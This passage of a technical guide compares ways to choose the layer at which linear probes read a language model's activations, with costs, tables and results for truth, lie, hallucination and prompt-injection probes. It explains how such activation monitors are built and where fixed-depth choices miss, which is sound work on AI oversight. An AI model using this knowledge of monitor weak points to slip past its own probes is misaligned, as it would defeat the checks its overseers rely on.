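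2. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets. Keep related examples in the same set, such as the two halves of a pair or all questions from one template.
3. Run the model once over all three sets and save the residual stream after every layer at the token the probe will read. If the readout averages over tokens, save only the average.
4. For each layer, rescale the activations using the training set's mean and spread, then fit probes on the training set with several penalties on large weights.
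5. Score every probe on the validation set, and choose the layer and the penalty there. If neighbouring layers score about the same, take one near the middle of the plateau, so that a small shift of the curve on new texts costs little.
6. Score the chosen probe once on the test set and report that result, which selection optimism can't inflate.
7. Keep the whole curve of validation scores, along with every example's score at every layer.

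A second validation set from another source is also useful, because the best layer can move on unfamiliar texts.

### What a sweep costs

Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. At two bytes per number, one example takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 MB. The table shows how storage falls with fewer layers.

| Layers saved | Per example | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 1.3 MB | 131 GB |
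| 10 | 164 kB | 16.4 GB |
| 3 | 49 kB | 4.9 GB |
| 1 | 16 kB | 1.6 GB |

These figures are for one vector per layer. Saving every token of 100,000 statements with 40 tokens each would take 5.2 TB.

Probing every layer of a very large model takes little more computation than probing one, because fitting the probes takes far less than running the model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations for those statements. One step of fitting a logistic regression takes about 3 × 10⁹, so even 100 steps for each of eight penalties at each of 80 layers take less than a thousandth of the computation needed to run the model.

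In small models, the balance is different. Batra and colleagues spent 50 GPU-hours training probes and only 14 extracting activations.

If disk space is limited, people can save all 80 layers for the first 5,000 examples (6.6 GB), choose a layer, and save only that one for the other 95,000. The model still runs just once on each text. Saving a few neighbouring layers as well takes little extra space and helps if the best layer changes when there are more labels.

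### Testing only a few depths

A coarse grid is a short list of depths to test instead of every layer. In one experiment, Wu and Wei tried only 60, 70 and 80% of the depth. In each of the seven Qwen2.5 models, one of these depths is within two layers of the best layer for probing truth. In the 72B model, these are layers 48, 56 and 64, and storing only those layers reduces storage for 100,000 examples from 131 GB to 4.9 GB.

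In an 80-layer model, any peak between 60 and 80% of the depth is at most four layers from the nearest layer on the grid. By the earlier estimate, a probe placed eight layers too early loses 0.01 to 0.02 in AUROC. If the score falls along a parabola, a probe four layers from the peak loses about a quarter as much, or at most 0.005.

The grid misses the peak when the peak is outside this range, and this might not be apparent from the grid's scores. The layers chosen for the lie probes on Llama 3.3 70B were all outside the range, and so were the best layers for detecting prompt injection in all eight models.

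The grid also needs extending when the best depth is at its edge, as it is for truth in the 72B model. A safer plan is to test ten depths from 10% to 100%, then every layer between the best depth and its neighbours on the grid.

### Probes that read every layer

Another option is a probe with no layer to choose, such as CC++, which Wu and Wei took from Anthropic's work on blocking jailbreaks. It scores a text in four steps:

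1. At each token, divide each layer's vector by its root mean square, so that layers with large activations don't dominate, and join the results into one long vector.
2. Multiply this vector by a list of weights to get a score for the token.
3. Smooth the scores along the text. Each smoothed value is 2/17 of the current token's score plus 15/17 of the previous smoothed value.
4. Take the highest smoothed value, ignoring roughly the first 16 tokens, as the score of the text.

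A probe that reads every layer computes its score as a sum over layers, so a monitoring system can add each layer's share as the model runs, without storing activations. In Qwen2.5-72B, the extra computation is about a hundred-thousandth of the model's own. Training the probe is harder than using it, because saving activations from every layer at every token takes so much space that people may have to rerun the model on each pass through the data.

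CC++ also needs more labels, since it has as many weights as all the single-layer probes combined. The table gives the smallest tested number of labels at which CC++ beat a single-layer, last-token probe for truth.

| Qwen2.5 model | Weights, single layer | Weights, CC++ | Labels at which CC++ first leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 21,504 | 31,623 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 43,008 | 31,623 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 73,728 | 31,623 |
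| 7B | 3,584 | 100,352 | 31,623 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 245,760 | 10,000 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 327,680 | 10,000 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 655,360 | 10,000 |

Wu and Wei tested label counts that were each about three times the last, so the true crossing is between a third of the number in the table and that number. For the 32B model, the two curves cross at about 9,100 labels.

With 32 labels, CC++ trails a well-placed single-layer probe by as much as 0.28 AUROC, with the largest gap in the 72B model. With a million labels, CC++ leads by 0.08 in the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 in the 32B and 72B models, so the single-layer probe is almost as good in a large model.

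Results from smaller models can help predict which probe to use. Wu and Wei fitted their scaling laws to the models up to 14B and predicted a crossing at 9,300 labels for the 32B model. They tested such predictions in 200 random cases, covering all six of their attributes and the larger models of three families. Choosing by the laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases, compared with 68% for switching to CC++ at 10,000 labels and 61% for always using CC++.

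CC++ uses all the tokens as well as all the layers, so the comparison doesn't show that using all the layers helps. In a separate experiment, Wu and Wei kept the probe on one layer but let it learn how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens. With 10,000 labels, this probe's error was lower than the last-token probe's by 0.046 in the 1.5B model, 0.040 in the 7B and 0.025 in the 32B.

This probe began to outperform the others at 3,162 labels in the 1.5B model, 1,000 in the 7B and 316 in the 32B, far fewer than CC++ needed. Someone with a few thousand labels may gain more from reading extra tokens at one layer than from reading extra layers.

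### Learned combinations of layers

A simpler way to use every layer is to learn one weight per layer and probe the weighted sum of their vectors:

z = w(0) × h(0) + w(1) × h(1) + … + w(L) × h(L)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The weighted sum adds only a few dozen parameters, but its flexibility is limited because h(l) already contains everything that layers 1 to l have added. For example, weights of 0.5 on layers 10 and 20 keep all of what layers 1 to 10 added and half of what layers 11 to 20 added. The sum can't give a later layer's contribution more weight than an earlier one's, so it can't isolate what layer 20 added.

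*Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) tested a weighted sum of layers on four models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. The five classification tasks included identifying the intent of a bank customer's message and the emotion in a short text. The weighted sum did worse than the best single layer in all 20 combinations of model and task. Batra and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT-like models, where a learned mix of layers averaged 0.683, compared with 0.692 for the last layer and 0.715 for the best one.

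Ulanovski and colleagues propose a graph neural network in which each layer is a node, represented by the average of its activations over tokens. Each node updates its vector once or twice using its neighbours' vectors, and the average or sum of the nodes' vectors is then the input to a classifier. In the preferred version, the Cayley-Encoder, every node has four neighbours. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks for Llama3-8B.

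| Method | Layers used | Trained weights before the classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | One | None | 64.9 |
| Weighted sum | All | 33 | 57.6 |
| Small neural network | Last | 1.18 million | 84.0 |
| Cayley-Encoder | All | 1.18 million | 88.2 |

The Cayley-Encoder beats the best layer by 23 points, but a small neural network on the last layer alone achieves 19 of those points. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than combining layers, such as the extra trained weights. A safety probe may not benefit as much from a small neural network. When Wu and Wei replaced their linear truth probe with one on the same layer, the average change in AUROC over 13 models was at most 0.004.

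The case for combining layers is stronger on sentence similarity. In all four models, the Cayley-Encoder scored 2 to 9 points higher than the best single layer on the main similarity benchmark, while the small neural network on the last layer scored lower than the best single layer.

Ulanovski and colleagues also found that, with only eight examples per class, their graph networks beat the best layer on three of the five classification tasks. One of those tasks has 77 classes, so it still needed 616 labels. They tested no safety attributes and no model above 14 billion parameters.

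### Choosing a layer without labels

Batra and colleagues propose the Stable Geometry Index, which selects a layer from the shape of its activations. For each layer, it takes the vectors of 10% of the texts and calculates their singular values, which measure how far the vectors spread along each independent direction. The index is a sum of four terms:

G = R + C + S + P

- C (capacity) is high when the vectors spread over many directions. It depends on the exponential of an entropy like the one Skean and colleagues used to measure compression, calculated here from each singular value's share of the total.
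- R (residual) is high when the singular values, plotted in order on logarithmic scales, are far from a straight line.
- S (stability) is high when the largest singular value isn't many times the smallest, and when nearby points spread out in many directions.
- P (depth prior) favours later layers. It depends on d⁴(1 − d), where d is the relative depth, and peaks at d = 0.8.

The method rescales the measurements across the model's layers and picks the layer with the highest sum.

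Batra and colleagues limit their main claim to encoders. They tested 12, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on eight datasets. On average across 383 combinations of model, dataset, readout and probe type, the layer selected with the index scored 1.20 percentage points above the last layer, and the best layer scored 3.00 points above the last. The index therefore recovered 40% of the possible gain.

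For models that predict the next token, the gain was only 0.11 points over 48 combinations, all multiple-choice tests. A later test on one larger model of this kind, Qwen3.5-4B, found a gain of 0.89 points over six combinations. These results are very little evidence for using the index on a chat model.

Part of the gain comes from the term P, a built-in preference for one depth. Without P, the gain fell from 1.20 to 0.73 points. The main comparison doesn't include a rule that always picks the layer at 80% of the depth, so it's unclear how much the other three terms improve on such a rule.

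The index also doesn't take into account which attribute is being probed, so it selects the same layer for a truth probe and a sentiment probe if they use the same texts and readout. Since training the probe requires labels anyway, the same labels can be used to choose the layer by cross-validation.

The index saves time. In Batra and colleagues' study, measuring the geometry took 2.2 GPU-hours, far less than training the probes. The saving would matter much less in a 72-billion-parameter model, where running the model takes most of the computation.

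### Searching with Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation looks for the maximum of an unknown function in as few tests as possible. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, use it to place a probe that flags invented names, dates and citations. They first train probes at three random layers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth curves, then predicts the score at every untested layer and how uncertain that prediction is. The next layer to test is the one with the highest expected improvement:

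EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Here b is the best score so far, μ is the predicted score, σ is its uncertainty, and Φ and φ are the cumulative normal distribution and its density. Suppose b is 0.90. A layer with a predicted score of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.01 has an expected improvement of 0.004, while a layer with a predicted score of 0.88 and an uncertainty of 0.04 has an expected improvement of 0.008. The search tries the second layer first because its score is more likely to be well above 0.90.

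Liang and Wang ran five such steps, so they tested at most eight layers per model. The search selected layer 22 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B they report layer 29, but that model has only 28 layers, so it isn't clear how they number the layers. They don't compare the search with a full sweep or with random choices.

The search also provably gets arbitrarily close to the best layer's score if it runs long enough. This guarantee is of little practical use here, because 32 tests would cover every layer of the Llama model. Testing eight evenly spaced layers would get within two layers of any peak.

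Bayesian optimisation makes sense when each test takes a lot of compute. This happens, for example, when the probe is trained together with small changes to the model, because those changes make saved activations out of date. For a linear probe on a frozen model, testing every layer is simpler.

### Matching the method to the situation

| Method | Labels | Computation besides running the model | Evidence |
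|---|---|---|---|
| Full sweep | Enough to train and validate | One set of fits per layer | Tests the attribute itself on the new model |
| Coarse grid | The same | 3 to 10 sets of fits | Within two layers of the best for truth in seven Qwen2.5 models |
| CC++ | About 10,000 to 30,000 or more | Training on all layers and tokens | Crossings for truth in Qwen2.5; choice of probe tested on six attributes |
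| Weighted sum | Same as for a probe | A few dozen extra weights | Worse than the best layer in 20 of 20 comparisons |
| Graph network | At least 8 to 32 per class | About 0.4 to 1.2 million extra weights | Better than the best layer on topics, intents and emotions; no safety attributes |
| Stable Geometry Index | None to choose the layer | Singular values at every layer | 12 encoders; almost no gain in next-token models |
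| Bayesian optimisation | Enough to train and validate | About 8 probes | Two models, with no comparison to a sweep |

With a few hundred labels, scores are too noisy to tell neighbouring layers apart. On 100 validation examples, half from each class, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03. The best plan is to train single-layer linear probes at three to five depths, score them by cross-validation, and default to a depth from earlier work unless another is clearly better. With as few as 8 to 16 examples per class, it is also worth trying a probe on the input to the feedforward network at 60% of the model's depth.

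With 10,000 labels or more, it makes sense to train both a single-layer probe and CC++ and compare them on validation data. In models of 32 billion parameters or more, the difference may be too small to justify the extra training.

If running a model on every labelled text would take too much computation, a sweep on a few thousand texts is better than none. If no tested layer lies beyond 80% of the depth, each forward pass can stop there, which saves about a fifth of the computation. The best depth in a smaller model of the same family is a possible centre for the grid of layers to test, but the grid should still extend well to either side.

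A study that compares model sizes should sweep every layer of every model. Probing at a fixed fraction of each model's depth can't show whether the best relative depth changes with size, and choosing layers with the Stable Geometry Index would bias the results towards 80% depth. If full sweeps are impossible, the study should test the same relative depths in every model.

### When a fixed fraction is good enough

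A fixed fraction of the model's depth is a reasonable default when the attribute depends on the meaning of a whole sentence or text, the probe is trained on the new model, and a loss of 0.01 to 0.02 in AUROC is acceptable. For a last-token probe, 0.7 is sensible. A fixed fraction is a poor default for attributes that single words reveal, for detecting prompt injection, and for monitors that must raise very few false alarms.

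Before relying on the default depth of 0.7, people should also train probes at depths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 and compare all five on validation data. In an 80-layer model, these are layers 8, 24, 40, 56 and 72, and storing their activations for 100,000 examples takes 8.2 GB. If another depth beats the default by more than the acceptable loss, a full sweep is worth the effort. If the probe at 0.1 does about as well as the default, a classifier that uses only the words may do just as well, and the probe may have learned vocabulary instead of the attribute.

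This check would probably reveal a peak in the first half of the model, like those of the lie probes on Llama 3.3 70B. But it could miss a smaller error, such as the one for truth in Qwen2.5-72B, where the best layer, 64, is halfway between the tested layers 56 and 72.
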